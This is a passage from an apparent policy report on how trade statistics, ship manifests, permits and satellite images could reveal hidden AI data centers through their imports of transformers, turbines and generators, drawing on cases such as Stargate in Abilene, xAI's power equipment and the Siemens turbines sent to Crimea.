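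The Coalition's comparison for Vietnam has none of these controls. It uses data for two years and one broad heading, with no comparison group of products that the tariffs did not affect and no comparison country where rerouting would make no sense. Adding these controls would not require private data, since Chupilkin and colleagues worked mainly from UN Comtrade.

Their method would still struggle to find a single data center. It detected a pattern across thousands of product codes after a known date, in countries already under suspicion. An owner who needs two transformers leaves only two missing entries, on a date the analyst does not know. As in Fisman and Wei's study of tax evasion, the average across many products is much more reliable than the result for any one product.

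Small importing countries are an exception because an analyst can investigate individual machines. Suppose European countries report exporting two transformers above 10 MVA to Armenia in a year and Armenia reports importing none. The transformers may have arrived late or been recorded under the wrong code. If neither is true, the exporter can identify the buyer. The gap would appear in Armenia's trade statistics even if the data center were in Russia, so a search for sites in one country has to include its neighbors' statistics.

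The comparison is also slow, because Chupilkin and colleagues used annual figures to reduce the effect of travel times. With annual figures, a transformer that left Europe in February 2026 would not show up as missing until 2027.

### Whether weight prevents a detour

Large transformers are also harder to route through a third country because they need heavy-lift equipment. Only some ports can unload and reload one, and doing so creates records at the port and with the transport company. Buyers therefore have more reason to avoid an extra stop for transformers than for chips, which can travel as ordinary air freight and be rerouted at little cost.

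But goods can have a false declared destination without taking a physical detour. A transformer can stay on the same ship while a trader resells it to a buyer in another country. It can also travel overland toward Kazakhstan and stop in Russia, which makes the real journey shorter than the declared one. Chupilkin and colleagues found large quantities of tractors and vehicles missing, as well as phones and computers, so weight did not prevent this kind of diversion.

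Satellite images are unlikely to reveal a detour through a third country. Jung (2026), in *Watching Trade from Space*, estimated port activity from radar images, night lights and published port characteristics. For American ports left out of the training data, the estimated and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.71. The radar also detected activity at western Russian ports that ship-tracking signals had stopped recording after the 2022 sanctions. But it measures movement across a square of about 28 square kilometers over a month, so one transformer would not visibly change the total.

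A large transformer's design may be better evidence of where it will be used than its weight is. Manufacturers build large units for a particular voltage and grid frequency. If a buyer in a country with a 50-hertz grid orders a 60-hertz unit, the manufacturer has good reason to ask where it is going. But neighboring countries often use the same standards, and international trade statistics don't record voltage or frequency.

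## Records of individual shipments

Trade statistics never include buyers' names, so an analyst who finds a suspicious gap between two countries' figures can't tell from them which companies to ask about it. Records of individual shipments often include the names of the companies involved. Some countries release these records, usually through data firms and much faster than official statistics. But the records cover only part of a country's trade, and the company listed as the recipient may just be handling the delivery.

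### Four kinds of record

A ship's manifest is the carrier's list of the cargo on board. A bill of lading is the carrier's document for one shipment, and each manifest entry generally summarizes one bill. Data firms therefore call American manifest data "bill of lading data," although the bills themselves stay with the carrier, the parties and their banks. The importer or exporter, not the carrier, files the customs declaration, which adds the tariff code and value.

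| Record | Who can see it | What it usually includes | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ship manifest data | Anyone who pays | Shipper, recipient, description, weight, ports | Tariff code, value |
| Original bill of lading | Carrier, shipper, recipient, banks | The same details and the contract terms | Tariff code, value |
| Declarations sold by data firms | Subscribers | Tariff code, description, quantity, value, date | Company names, in some countries |
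| Full customs declarations | The customs service | All of these, for every means of transport | The final user, if a trader is the importer |

Coverage of shipment records varies by country. *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2021), a study by Federal Reserve economists, used records from the data service Panjiva. Panjiva covered 17 countries, mostly in Latin America, along with the United States, India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. It also had older records from China, which stopped making them available in 2018.

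PIERS, a competing product, also covers Turkey, Vietnam and the Philippines, according to S&P Global's *Access U.S. customs trade data through bill of lading search*. Its records for Argentina name only importers. Neither product's list includes Malaysia, South Korea, Japan or any Gulf state. Versino and Cojazzi (2011), in *Estimation of trade flows related to export-controlled dual-use items*, found no shipment data for any of the EU's 27 members at the time.

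Some shipments to these countries should still appear in a supplier country's records, such as India's export data.

### American disclosure rules

The United States releases manifest data every day, with up to 22 fields for each shipment. The federal rule, eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, lists the fields, which include the names and addresses of the shipper, the recipient (the "consignee") and the "notify party," whom the carrier notifies when the cargo arrives. They also include the ship, ports, weight, number of pieces and a description of the goods.

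An importer can have its own name and its suppliers' names removed from the public records for two years at a time, without showing that publication would cause harm. The other fields stay public, so the record still shows that a transformer was imported, but not who bought it. Accredited journalists may examine the manifests and copy a protected name, but they may not publish it while the protection lasts. The Treasury can also withhold a whole record if it finds that disclosure is likely to lead to injury or property damage.

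According to Flaaen and colleagues, 17 percent of American import records in 2021 lacked an identified recipient and 34 percent lacked an identified shipper. A company that asks for its name to be withheld may still appear in the records, because it has to renew the request and file a separate one for every name it uses. Walmart's recorded shipments are close to zero in most months but jump in a few, probably because its requests had briefly expired. An analyst watching a secretive buyer can look for similar lapses.

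The rules for exports are stricter. The public can learn the American shipper's name, the general type of cargo, its weight and its destination, but not who will receive it. American records are therefore most useful for finding data centers inside the United States. For a cluster abroad, they might show that a turbine maker shipped 200 tonnes of machinery to a port in Saudi Arabia, but the analyst would have to find the buyer some other way.

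### Cargo that arrives by air or land

Public American manifest data cover only ships. The law's list of public details mentions aircraft and airports (GovInfo, *Title 19—Customs Duties*), and Panjiva sued to get aircraft manifests as well. In *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020), published by Justia, a federal appeals court ruled that the government has to disclose only ship manifests.

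The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that campaigns for wider disclosure, says in *A Bipartisan Fix, 30 Years in the Making* (2026) that Congress made aircraft manifests public in 1996, then made them confidential again through a drafting error in another bill the same year. It estimates that air cargo and cross-border trucking carry close to half of American imports by value.

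How much this matters depends on the supplier country. The table uses 2019 figures from Flaaen and colleagues.

| Supplier country | Share of US imports by value that came by ship |
|---|---|
| Japan | 72% |
| China | 64% |
| Germany | 52% |
| Mexico | 9% |
| Canada | 5% |

Mexico is a major source of switchgear for the United States, and Canada has supplied modular electrical rooms, so much of a data center's electrical equipment could enter without a public record. AI servers are also likely to be missing from public records, because they are valuable enough for their weight to ship by air. Large transformers from Asia or Europe have to come by sea, so they are among the few parts of a data center that public manifests cover well.

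The U.S. Senate's *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025* (2025) would open aircraft and vehicle manifests to the public. By August 2026, according to FDD, a version covering aircraft, trucks and trains was in a package of Senate amendments to the annual defense bill. AAR's *Railroads Oppose the Manifest Modernization Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the railroads' trade association, warns of cargo theft and security risks, and points out that customs officers already screen every rail shipment entering the country. That screening does not help outside researchers.

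### What a record looks like

Sample records on ImportGenius, a site that sells manifest data, show how much the entries vary. The first row is from the site's page *AB Energy USA LLC*, and the others are from its page *GE Power Conversion India Pvt Ltd*. All three shipments arrived in late 2025.

| Description | Weight | Packages | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating gas engine genset | 243,090 kg | 31 | AB Energy USA LLC |
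| Power station | 444,000 kg | 24 | N/A |
| Inverter power station | 96,000 kg | 12 | N/A |

The gas engine record is the clearest, but the importer appears to be the manufacturer's own American company, so the engines could have gone to a data center, a greenhouse or a warehouse. Their capacity is also uncertain, but it is probably much lower than the roughly 37 MW given by the weight ratio that the Energy for Growth Hub used for large diesel sets. Gas engines usually weigh more than diesel engines of the same output, and some of the 31 packages may hold exhaust or cooling equipment.

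The "power station" weighs as much as four 100 MVA transformers, but its 24 packages average 18.5 tonnes each, which is more consistent with medium-sized units. The supplier's other shipment suggests that these are inverter stations, which solar farms and grid batteries use. ImportGenius lists the country of origin as Sri Lanka, although the supplier is Indian. The government's 22 fields don't include a country of origin, so ImportGenius may have inferred it from the port where the cargo was loaded.

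Other descriptions are too vague to use. ImportGenius' *Siemens Energy Industrial Turbomach* lists a shipment from the turbine maker's address in Lincoln, England, described as "power machinery parts", with no tariff code. Panjiva fills such gaps with an algorithm that predicts the code from the description. Flaaen and colleagues found that it assigned a code to about 95 percent of American import records in most years, though those codes may not be right. More than 60 percent of records did not give the value of the goods.

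The named recipient can be misleading too. Most of the ten largest recipients of American containers in 2020 were freight and logistics companies. One of them, Expeditors International, received 5 percent of the total.

### Why container counts miss transformers

Data firms often measure trade in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEUs), where one TEU is a standard 20-foot container. *Data center boom threatens US consumer electronics imports* (Johnson, 2026) reports, using PIERS data, that the United States imported 1.78 million TEUs of consumer electronics in 2025, 2.2 percent fewer than the year before. TEUs work well for measuring trade in televisions and laptops.

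A 100 MVA transformer is too heavy for a container, so it travels as a separate piece of cargo, has no container number and is not counted in TEUs. If a country's transformer imports doubled, the container figures might show only a few more boxes of fans, radiators and fittings.

The transformer still has its own manifest record, and nearly every American import record includes a weight. An analyst can therefore search for shipments with no container number and a few pieces that weigh at least about 50 tonnes each. Few products other than industrial machinery fit that description. But the weight usually excludes oil, so the earlier formula will underestimate the transformer's capacity.

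### From a shipment to a site

Suppose the two transformers for the hypothetical 100 MW site arrive in Houston from South Korea. An analyst finds a record that describes the cargo as "power transformer" and lists two main pieces and a weight of 140 tonnes, excluding oil. According to Flaaen and colleagues, the data are reasonably complete after 10 to 14 days. With a 14-day delay, the middle case of the earlier warning calculation would give 136 days of warning instead of 89.

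The analyst can next check the recipient. A power company suggests an ordinary substation. A freight agent's name is little help by itself, but the notify party may be a construction company, and the agent may have handled other equipment for the same customer. If the recipient is a new company with no other recorded imports, the analyst can look for its directors and address in company registers.

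One project can involve many shipments. According to *Fermi America Receives Six SGT-800 Turbines at Port of Houston*, a brief news summary, six gas turbines and their generators for Fermi America's private power grid arrived on seven ships from four countries. Moving them out of the port took more than 400 truckloads. An analyst who saw only one of those ships would have seriously underestimated the project, so it helps to search for other shipments to the same recipient over several months.

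The port narrows down the location only a little, since a transformer can travel hundreds of miles by rail or barge. Road permits are more precise because they generally specify the route. In the United States, a truck and its load can normally weigh no more than about 36 tonnes on interstate highways, so a carrier with a heavier load needs a permit from each state it crosses. If the transformer goes most of the way by rail, the permit may cover only the last few miles, which is the part the analyst most needs. States differ in how readily they release these permits, and many countries do not release them at all.

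The analyst can then check satellite images of the place where the route ends. A large transformer is several meters long, and its concrete base and the high-voltage lines leading to it are visible before it arrives. If the base is empty in an image taken before the delivery date and holds a transformer in the next image, taken after it, that would be good evidence that the shipment went to that site. Building and air-pollution permits can help show whether the site is a data center or a factory.

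Each step in tracing a shipment to a data center can fail, and a careful owner can make several fail at once. The owner could have its name withheld from the shipment records, import the transformers through the manufacturer's local subsidiary, and store them for six months before moving them. An analyst could also identify the wrong site if a nearby substation received a similar delivery.

### Backup generators for Stargate

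Reporters used several of these steps to investigate backup generators for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues, in *Buried in Stargate's Permits* (2026), found that the site's air permit listed 62 emergency generators with a total capacity of about 170 MW. Twenty-eight of them had engines from Baudouin, a French brand owned by the Chinese company Weichai.

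The news outlet Hunterbrook Media obtained shipment records from the data firm Importinfo. They showed that Weichai's shipments to the United States had risen sharply. Weichai and Baudouin were sending engines, spare parts and other goods, but no complete generating sets for data centers, so some other company had to be assembling the sets.

The reporters identified two companies that sold such sets to data centers: Generac, from Wisconsin, and IGSA, a smaller Mexican company. They phoned IGSA's office in Laredo, Texas, where an employee mentioned an order for "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8." The name on the air permit was Abilene DC 1, LLC. The reporters concluded that IGSA might be supplying at least some of the 28 generators.

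They also checked photographs that IGSA had posted of a large installation in Texas. They compared tree lines, concrete pads and walls at more than 20 data centers and matched the photographs to a different company's site in Houston. Recent satellite and aerial images of Abilene showed that the area for the generators was still empty.

The shipment records showed a rise in engine imports and helped rule out direct deliveries of finished generators, but they would not have led anyone to Abilene on their own. The location, the number of machines and their capacity came from the permit, and a secret site might not have a public permit. The reporters also started with a known data center, which is much easier than starting with a shipment and looking for its destination.

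The supply chain would also complicate a search by tariff code, because diesel engines without generators fall under heading 8408, outside the codes for generating sets. If IGSA assembled the sets in Mexico and trucked them through Laredo, they would have no public manifest. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist the reporters interviewed, said 170 MW was a modest amount of backup for the site. An estimate of the site's size based on its generators would therefore have been too low.

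Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund held Generac shares when the article came out. That is a reason to be cautious about the article's prediction that Generac will dominate this market, but less of a reason to doubt the contents of the permit.

### Lessons from nuclear trade

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has worked on a similar problem since 2007, helping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) find trade data that might reveal undeclared nuclear activities. The main difficulty, according to Versino, Cojazzi and Contini in *Understanding nuclear trade*, is that a controlled item can fall under several tariff codes, and those codes can also cover many uncontrolled items.

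Their example is a type of pressure gauge that uranium enrichment plants use. Chemical plants and chip factories also use it, and it shares subheading 9026.20 with ordinary gauges. The controlled gauges cost around $1,000, more than most ordinary ones and less than the most sophisticated. The researchers therefore took two years of monthly exports to one country and kept only the entries with an average price between $800 and $1,200, which left a short list of trades worth investigating.

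This filter works best on individual shipments. In monthly totals, one $1,000 gauge and three $200 gauges average $400, so the filter would exclude the controlled gauge. A gauge at $200 and one at $1,800 average $1,000, so the filter would wrongly keep them.

A price filter could help find coolant distribution units among the unrelated machinery in 8419.89, because they differ physically from that machinery and may have a typical price. It would help less with transformers. It could separate a 100 MVA unit from a 12 MVA one, but not a data center's transformer from a power company's, because both buyers pay similar prices for the same machine.

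The JRC later tried to estimate how likely trade under each code was to be nuclear. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas*, multiplied two probabilities:

chance of nuclear use = share of the code's trade that is the controlled item × share of the controlled item that goes to nuclear uses

Specialists estimated the order of magnitude of each share from their knowledge of the codes, the trade and the goods. Only 17 commodities scored high enough to stay in the atlas, and even these varied widely:

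| Relevance of the code | Commodities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 5 | Uranium ore, reactors and their parts |
| High | 3 | Heavy water, beryllium |
| Medium | 3 | Zirconium, machinery for separating isotopes |
| Low | 6 | Nickel powder, tungsten articles |

The pressure gauges are not among the 17. The best codes are for goods with hardly any other use, such as uranium ore, and no such code exists for a data center's power and cooling equipment. *Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026), the JRC's 2026 edition, still warns that the codes include non-nuclear goods. Versino and Cojazzi made the same point about European exports of goods with both civil and military uses, where totals by tariff code generally give only an upper limit on the trade in those goods.

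The formula also shows what shipment records add to a search for data centers. Suppose half of the transformers under 8504.23 are the right size for a 100 MW site, and 4 percent of those go to data centers. A transformer chosen at random from that code then has a 2 percent chance of going to a data center. If a shipment record lists the weight of a 100 MVA unit, the transformer is the right size, and the chance rises to 4 percent. Only information about the buyer can raise it much further.

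### Who could do the search

Customs services, outside researchers and international inspectors would have very different records. The last column is hypothetical for data centers, because no international inspectorate for them exists.

| | Outside researcher | Customs service | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment records | Public manifests and purchased data | Every declaration at its own border | Purchased data and whatever governments provide |
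| Protected company names | Hidden | Visible | Visible if a government shares them |
| Follow-up | Permits, images, phone calls | Questions to importers, inspection of cargo | Questions to governments, site visits if the treaty allows them |
| Main weakness | Many countries release nothing | Its own government may be hiding the site | Depends on governments' cooperation |

A customs service has the best data and could search it automatically. An article in WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine, argues that matching tariff codes to lists of controlled goods is not enough to find illicit shipments. It proposes training software to find unusual transactions in the records that every government already collects. Such software could flag a company that had never imported electrical equipment and then bought two 100 MVA transformers. It could also flag many honest companies building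 their first factory or solar farm, but customs officers can ask an importer what a machine is for.

An inspectorate might use trade data much as the IAEA does. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, governments report some of their nuclear-related trade to the agency, and its analysts compare those reports with data from other sources. They use a JRC program, The Big Table, to look up the tariff codes for each controlled item. A treaty on AI clusters could require similar reports on large transformers, turbines and generators, including the buyer and the place of installation.

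The exporting countries' reports would be especially valuable, because a government hiding a cluster can falsify its own import records but not South Korea's export records. If the host country reported no matching import, the inspectors could ask the manufacturer for the delivery address.

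## Used, relocated and leased equipment

A manufacturer knows where it delivered a new turbine, but it can lose track of the machine once the first owner sells it or rents it out. Data center developers now have a strong reason to buy used gas turbines, because new ones ordered in the United States take about six years to arrive on average, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), a summary of a Reuters article. Orders worldwide exceed 100 GW, while factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year. Buying a used turbine would let the builder of a hidden cluster avoid this wait and stay out of the manufacturer's order records.

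### What a low price reveals about age

The Harmonized System separates used goods from new ones in only a few cases, such as worn clothing and used tires. It classifies a twenty-year-old 40 MW gas turbine under 8411.82, the same code as a new one, and a refurbished 100 MVA transformer under 8504.23, also alongside new ones. The extra digits that the United States adds to these codes divide the machines by size or use, not by age. An importer may write "used" on the customs declaration, but published figures omit the description.

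Published figures still include the value, and used machines are usually cheaper. Reuters reported a recent sale in which two used 14.5 MW turbines cost $12.5 million together, while new ones would have cost about $35 million. An analyst who assumed the turbines were new would estimate about 10 MW of capacity from the $12.5 million, instead of 29 MW. Weight helps because it doesn't change with age. If the weight pointed to two 14.5 MW machines, a value per tonne of about a third of the usual amount would suggest that they were used.

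But an importer may also have understated the price, or the shipment may have lacked some parts. Asking prices vary too much to show which explanation is right. The dealer USP&E lists a 75 MW General Electric turbine from 1995 for $27 million, far less per megawatt than the typical prices in Bot Mutiny.

| Turbines | Price per MW |
|---|---|
| 1995 General Electric turbine, used | $0.36 million |
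| Two 14.5 MW turbines, used | $0.43 million |
| The same two turbines, new | $1.2 million |
| Refurbished turbines in general | $1.3 million |
| Used turbines in good condition | $1.5 million to $1.7 million |
| New turbines in general | $2 million to $2.5 million |

The new 14.5 MW turbines cost less per megawatt than a typical used machine, perhaps because the prices include different amounts of auxiliary equipment. A unit value of $1.5 million per megawatt could therefore indicate either a new or a used machine.

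Inflation makes the comparison harder. The law firm Foley & Lardner, citing Wood Mackenzie, says gas turbine prices have risen 195 percent since 2019, nearly tripling. The used pair sold for 36 percent of the current price of new ones. If small turbines followed the general trend, the same machines would have cost about that much new in 2019, and an analyst using 2019 prices would see nothing unusual about the price.

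Some machines are neither clearly new nor clearly used. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported in June that the American power company Hallador had acquired Siemens turbines that had never run. Siemens will refurbish them before Hallador installs them.

### Temporary imports, leases and repairs

According to UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics*, the general principle behind the UN's 2010 recommendations is that countries should count goods that add to or reduce their stock of material resources. A machine that stays for only a few months does not change that stock.

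The recommendations distinguish financial leases, under which the customer takes on most of the risks and benefits of ownership, from operating leases, under which the rental company keeps them. Statisticians who can't tell which kind a lease is may use its length as a guide, with one year as the dividing line.

| Movement across a border | Should the trade figures include it? |
|---|---|
| Sale of a used machine | Yes |
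| Financial lease, usually a year or longer | Yes |
| Operating lease, usually under a year | No |
| Other temporary admission, such as for a trade fair | No |
| Return of goods that the country had exported | Yes, as imports |
| Repair abroad and the journey home | No |

Suppose a rental company sends three 35 MW turbines on trailers to a data center in another country for eleven months. Neither country should count them, so comparing the two countries' records would show no gap, even though the site has received 105 MW of generating capacity. If the data center's owner extends the lease or buys the turbines, the host country should add them to its imports, but its statistical office may never learn of the change.

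The customs service has better information. Temporary admission normally requires a declaration and sets a deadline for the goods to leave, so inspectors could ask it for a list of turbines that had stayed past the deadline. If the turbines came by sea, the ship's manifest would also list them.

The exclusion for repairs creates a different gap, because a country could send six worn-out turbines abroad and get back six reliable ones without either shipment appearing in the figures. The exclusion does not cover work that turns the goods into a different product.

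According to UN Comtrade, countries "largely" follow these recommendations, so an analyst has to check the national rules for exceptions. For example, U.S. Census Bureau trade statistics excluded "certain temporary exports and imports" and articles repaired under warranty, according to a description archived in 2008.

Returned goods do count as imports, but they can appear under an unexpected code. Ruling N361684, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026), concerns empty steel cabinets for data centers. A company made them in the United States from Thai parts, stored them in a bonded warehouse in Mexico and wanted to bring the unsold ones back. CBP gave them two codes:

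- 9403.10.0040, for metal office furniture
- 9801.00.1092, for furniture that returns to the United States

The HS reserves Chapter 98 for national use, so the second code has no international equivalent. The American provision covers products that return without any improvement, but foreign products must return within three years of export. A rental company that had sent a German turbine from Texas to a customer abroad could therefore bring it back under Chapter 98, and an analyst who checked only 8411.82 could miss it.

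### Old transformers at Abilene

Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants as a stopgap, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. New large transformers can take up to five years to arrive, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. The Coalition gives no capacity or date for the refurbished ones.

Other sources show how much equipment the site needed and how soon. The first 200 MW entered service in September 2025, according to the data firm Cleanview. The construction company Mortenson built a 1 GW substation for a data center development in Abilene and switched on the first of its five main transformers by 19 December 2025, nine months after work began. Mortenson used temporary transformers to stay on schedule, though these may not be the ones that Crusoe refurbished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*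 estimates that the Stargate site had 824 MW of IT power by November 2026.

If the closed power plants were in the United States, moving their transformers to Texas created no border record. Any import record would date from when the plants were built and would name a power company as the buyer.

One closed power plant can hold enough transformers for several clusters. Bisnow's *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires Power Plant Site Near AI Data Centers* reports that xAI bought the site of a former 640 MW gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi. A plant of that size needs at least 640 MVA of transformers to send its full output to the grid. If the voltages were suitable, those transformers could supply three 100 MW sites with 200 MVA each. A search for a hidden cluster should therefore include the host country's closed power plants and any public road permits for heavy loads leaving them.

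### Aircraft engines that generate electricity

An aeroderivative turbine is a generator engine based on an aircraft engine. Some are new, such as those that TechSpot says GE Vernova is supplying to Crusoe to provide nearly 1 GW at Abilene. Others contain used aircraft engines. SEJ's *Old, Polluting Jet Engines Are Being Scavenged to Power Data Centers* (2026) reports that demand from data centers is bringing back into use engines from the thousands of retired aircraft parked in the Arizona desert.

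The main documented case is again in Mississippi, where xAI has installed eight converted jet engines to power its Colossus 2 data center. Сизов (2026) reports in *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни* that The New York Times found them through state permits and satellite images. The supplier, ProEnergy, rebuilds a General Electric engine commonly used on Boeing aircraft. Each unit delivers about 48 MW, according to Particle.news' *Data Centers Turn to Repurposed Jet Engines for Temporary Power*, so the eight would provide about 384 MW.

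Crusoe ordered 13 units with a combined capacity of 650 MW from ProEnergy in April 2026. Bot Mutiny warns that the order does not establish that these engines came from retired aircraft. ProEnergy makes its equipment in-house and tests it at its factory in Sedalia, Missouri, before delivery, according to Aerospace Online (2026).

An engine that goes from an American airline to Arizona, then to Missouri and Mississippi, never crosses a national border, so it does not appear in import or export statistics. If ProEnergy bought an engine abroad, the import record would normally list it under 8411.12, the subheading for large turbojets. That subheading includes passenger jet engines, and most lists of codes used to search for power plant equipment would leave it out.

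Another country with a suitable workshop could also import used jet engines, apparently for its airlines, and convert them into a power station. American export figures would be of little help because they combine civil aircraft products under one code. If the workshop were in a third country, the finished units should appear under the usual codes for turbines or generating sets.

Trailer-mounted units also leave less time for a search. If a turbine started running 30 days after it arrived, and the other delays matched the middle case in the earlier calculation of warning time, an analyst would learn of the import 61 days after the site had power.

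### xAI's power plant from abroad

In July 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that xAI was buying a power plant overseas and shipping it to the United States. *Elon Musk confirms xAI is buying an overseas power plant*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Musk, who runs xAI, confirmed this on social media. The plant's location, type and capacity were not made public. Tom's Hardware estimated that the planned data center, with a million AI chips, would need 1,400 to 1,960 MW.

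Unlike the transformers and jet engines, a plant from abroad would have to pass through American customs. Its owner would probably ship it in many parts over several months. The exporting country should also have records. For a plant of more than 1 GW, the weight alone might stand out in trade between two countries that rarely exchange such machines.

But xAI may import new turbines too. SemiAnalysis has also reported that the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility booked a 1.9 GW order to serve xAI. An analyst who saw turbines arrive from South Korea could not tell from the customs code whether they came from Doosan's factory or from a dismantled power station.

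### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

A correct record of a turbine's first delivery can become misleading if the owner later moves the turbine. In the summer of 2016, Siemens delivered four gas turbine sets for a planned power station at Taman, in southern Russia. A year later, the company said all four had ended up in Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine in 2014 and where EU sanctions prohibited such deliveries. The turbines were for two new power stations there, with a combined capacity of about 940 MW.

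Trade statistics could show, at most, that turbines or their parts had entered Russia. Siemens's joint venture in St. Petersburg built turbines, so the imports might have been recorded as components. The later journey to Crimea left no import record, because Russia treated it as a domestic delivery and Ukraine did not control the ports.

People with knowledge of the deliveries revealed the move to Reuters, which published their accounts in early July 2017. Siemens confirmed it later that month after receiving what it called credible information from reliable sources. The Russian buyer, Technopromexport, said it had bought the turbines on the secondary market and that Russian companies had modernized them. Trade totals could not have tested that explanation because they don't track individual machines, as serial numbers and the manufacturer's delivery records can.

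A treaty that required reports only on new deliveries would have the same weakness. Inspectors would also need to check later that each large turbine was still where its owner had said it would be.

### How much used and rented equipment is available

No public register lists all the used turbines for sale, but a few companies' figures give a sense of scale. USP&E says it owns more than 100 MW of equipment, has exclusive rights to sell another 1,200 MW and deals directly with the owners of 3,000 MW more, for a total of about 4,300 MW. ProEnergy has built 75 converted units since 2020 and has 52 more in assembly or on order. At 48 MW each, those 52 would provide about 2,500 MW.

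According to SemiAnalysis, the rental company Solaris owns about 600 MW of gas turbines, and about 400 MW of that serves xAI. The next table compares these supplies with the needs of two clusters that generate all their own power and have no spare generators.

| Supply | Capacity | Share needed for 100 MW | Share needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used equipment offered by USP&E | 4,300 MW | 2% | 23% |
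| ProEnergy units in assembly or on order | 2,500 MW | 4% | 40% |
| Solaris's whole fleet | 600 MW | 17% | More than the fleet |
| Solaris's turbines not serving xAI | 200 MW | 50% | More than the fleet |

These figures overstate what a new buyer could get. Owners in talks with USP&E can sell to someone else, and ProEnergy has already sold 21 units, or about 1 GW, to two data center projects. Of the 1,700 MW in Solaris's order book, 1,140 MW is for xAI.

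Even so, a 100 MW cluster could plausibly get all its power from used or rented machines. Three of ProEnergy's units would be enough, or four if the site had to keep running at full load after one failed. At the typical price for used turbines in good condition, 100 MW would cost $150 million to $170 million. A state that already has suitable equipment in closed power stations, or that makes its own as China does, would not need the international market.

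A 1 GW cluster would need at least 21 such units, or almost a quarter of what USP&E says it can offer. The buyer could combine smaller lots. One American supplier told Reuters of projects with more than 100 small gas turbines of different makes at one site, according to 凤凰网's *AI数据中心缺电 二手燃气轮机市场火热* (2026). If the turbines came from many countries, no single trade flow would rise by much.

But the buyer would have to approach many brokers, owners and repair companies, and those people notice who is asking. An American service manager at the Swiss company Sulzer told Reuters that someone asks him every few weeks for a used turbine for a data center. Inspectors looking for a cluster of this size might learn more from a few such dealers than from import figures.

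## Transformer imports and the data center boom in the United States

American developers are building data centers openly, on a scale no one could expect to hide. The boom shows clearly in US import figures, so the country is a good place to check how much of a rise in power equipment imports comes from data centers.

### Where the transformers come from

Public debate about transformer imports often relies on totals for all of heading 8504 rather than 8504.23 alone, the code for units above 10 MVA. The Coalition for a Prosperous America calculates that American imports under heading 8504 rose from $16.1 billion in 2020 to $35.4 billion in 2025.

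| Supplier | US imports under heading 8504 in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $6.3 billion | 18% |
| China | $3.6 billion | 10% |
| Thailand | $3.3 billion | 9% |
| Japan | $2.4 billion | 7% |
| Vietnam | $2.1 billion | 6% |
| All others | $17.7 billion | 50% |

China's direct sales have fallen by roughly a sixth from about $4.3 billion in 2020, although some Chinese goods may now arrive through Vietnam.

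South Korea ranks second, behind Mexico, as a supplier of substation equipment to the United States, though it is not among the top four suppliers under heading 8504 as a whole. Nam (2026), in *Korea's power equipment exports double in past 5 years*, cites Korea International Trade Association figures showing that Korean products made up 15.6 percent of American imports of substation equipment in 2025, up from 4.4 percent in 2020. Korea's sales of all power equipment to the United States rose from $800 million to $3.4 billion over the same period. The two rankings probably differ because Korea mainly sells large transformers, while much of the trade under heading 8504 is in small electronic goods. An analyst who used the whole heading would therefore underestimate South Korea's importance.

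Analysts also have to compare imports with domestic production. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide 80 percent of the American supply of power transformers in 2025 and 50 percent of the supply of distribution transformers, the smaller units that feed streets and buildings. Such shares depend on whether the analyst counts units, value or capacity. If a country makes ten 25 MVA transformers and imports ten 100 MVA transformers, imports are 50 percent of supply by number, 66 percent by value at CLASP's 2013 prices and 80 percent by capacity. Capacity is the right measure for estimating how many data centers a country could supply with power.

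### The count of 8,000 Chinese transformers

According to a widely repeated figure, the United States imported more than 8,000 "high-power" transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. The Coalition attributes the figure to Wood Mackenzie but doesn't give the minimum size for a "high-power" transformer.

Most of these transformers must have been much smaller than 100 MVA. At CLASP's 2013 price of €690,000 each, 8,000 units of that size would have cost €5.5 billion, far more than the $3.6 billion the United States spent on all Chinese goods under heading 8504 in 2025. Their combined capacity would have been 800,000 MVA, enough for 400 GW of data centers at the earlier example's 200 MVA per 100 MW site. American data centers used an average of about 23 GW in 2024.

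The 8,000 transformers cost less than $450,000 each on average, because the $3.6 billion also paid for power supplies and parts. CLASP's 25 MVA design cost €348,000 in 2013, before the recent rise in prices. Chinese manufacturers may charge less than European ones, but the typical unit was probably well below 25 MVA, and many may have been pad-mounted transformers of a few MVA.

Chinese export data support the general point that unit counts are a poor measure of transformer size. China's transformer exports to all countries rose 36 percent in 2025 to $8.9 billion, according to *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026). The average price per unit rose by about a third, to $28,200, so the number of transformers, about 315,000, barely grew. Nearly all the increase in export value came from higher prices, larger transformers or both.

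It is also unclear who bought the 8,000 units. The Coalition says they went to utilities, and that utility executives who visited a Chinese factory in January 2026 found that about half the units there were destined for the United States. But Ben Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, says utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier federal ban. A Citigroup analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *China's power equipment firms ride AI-driven boom* says the United States buys from Japan and South Korea instead of China. These accounts would be easier to reconcile if utilities avoided China mainly for large transformers and still bought small ones there.

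Analysts can test similar claims for 2026 because USITC's rule on nameplate weight covers both small and large liquid-filled transformers. A shipment total of 8,000 transformers of 100 MVA would weigh about 800,000 tonnes by the earlier weight formula, compared with about 58,000 tonnes for the same number of 3 MVA transformers.

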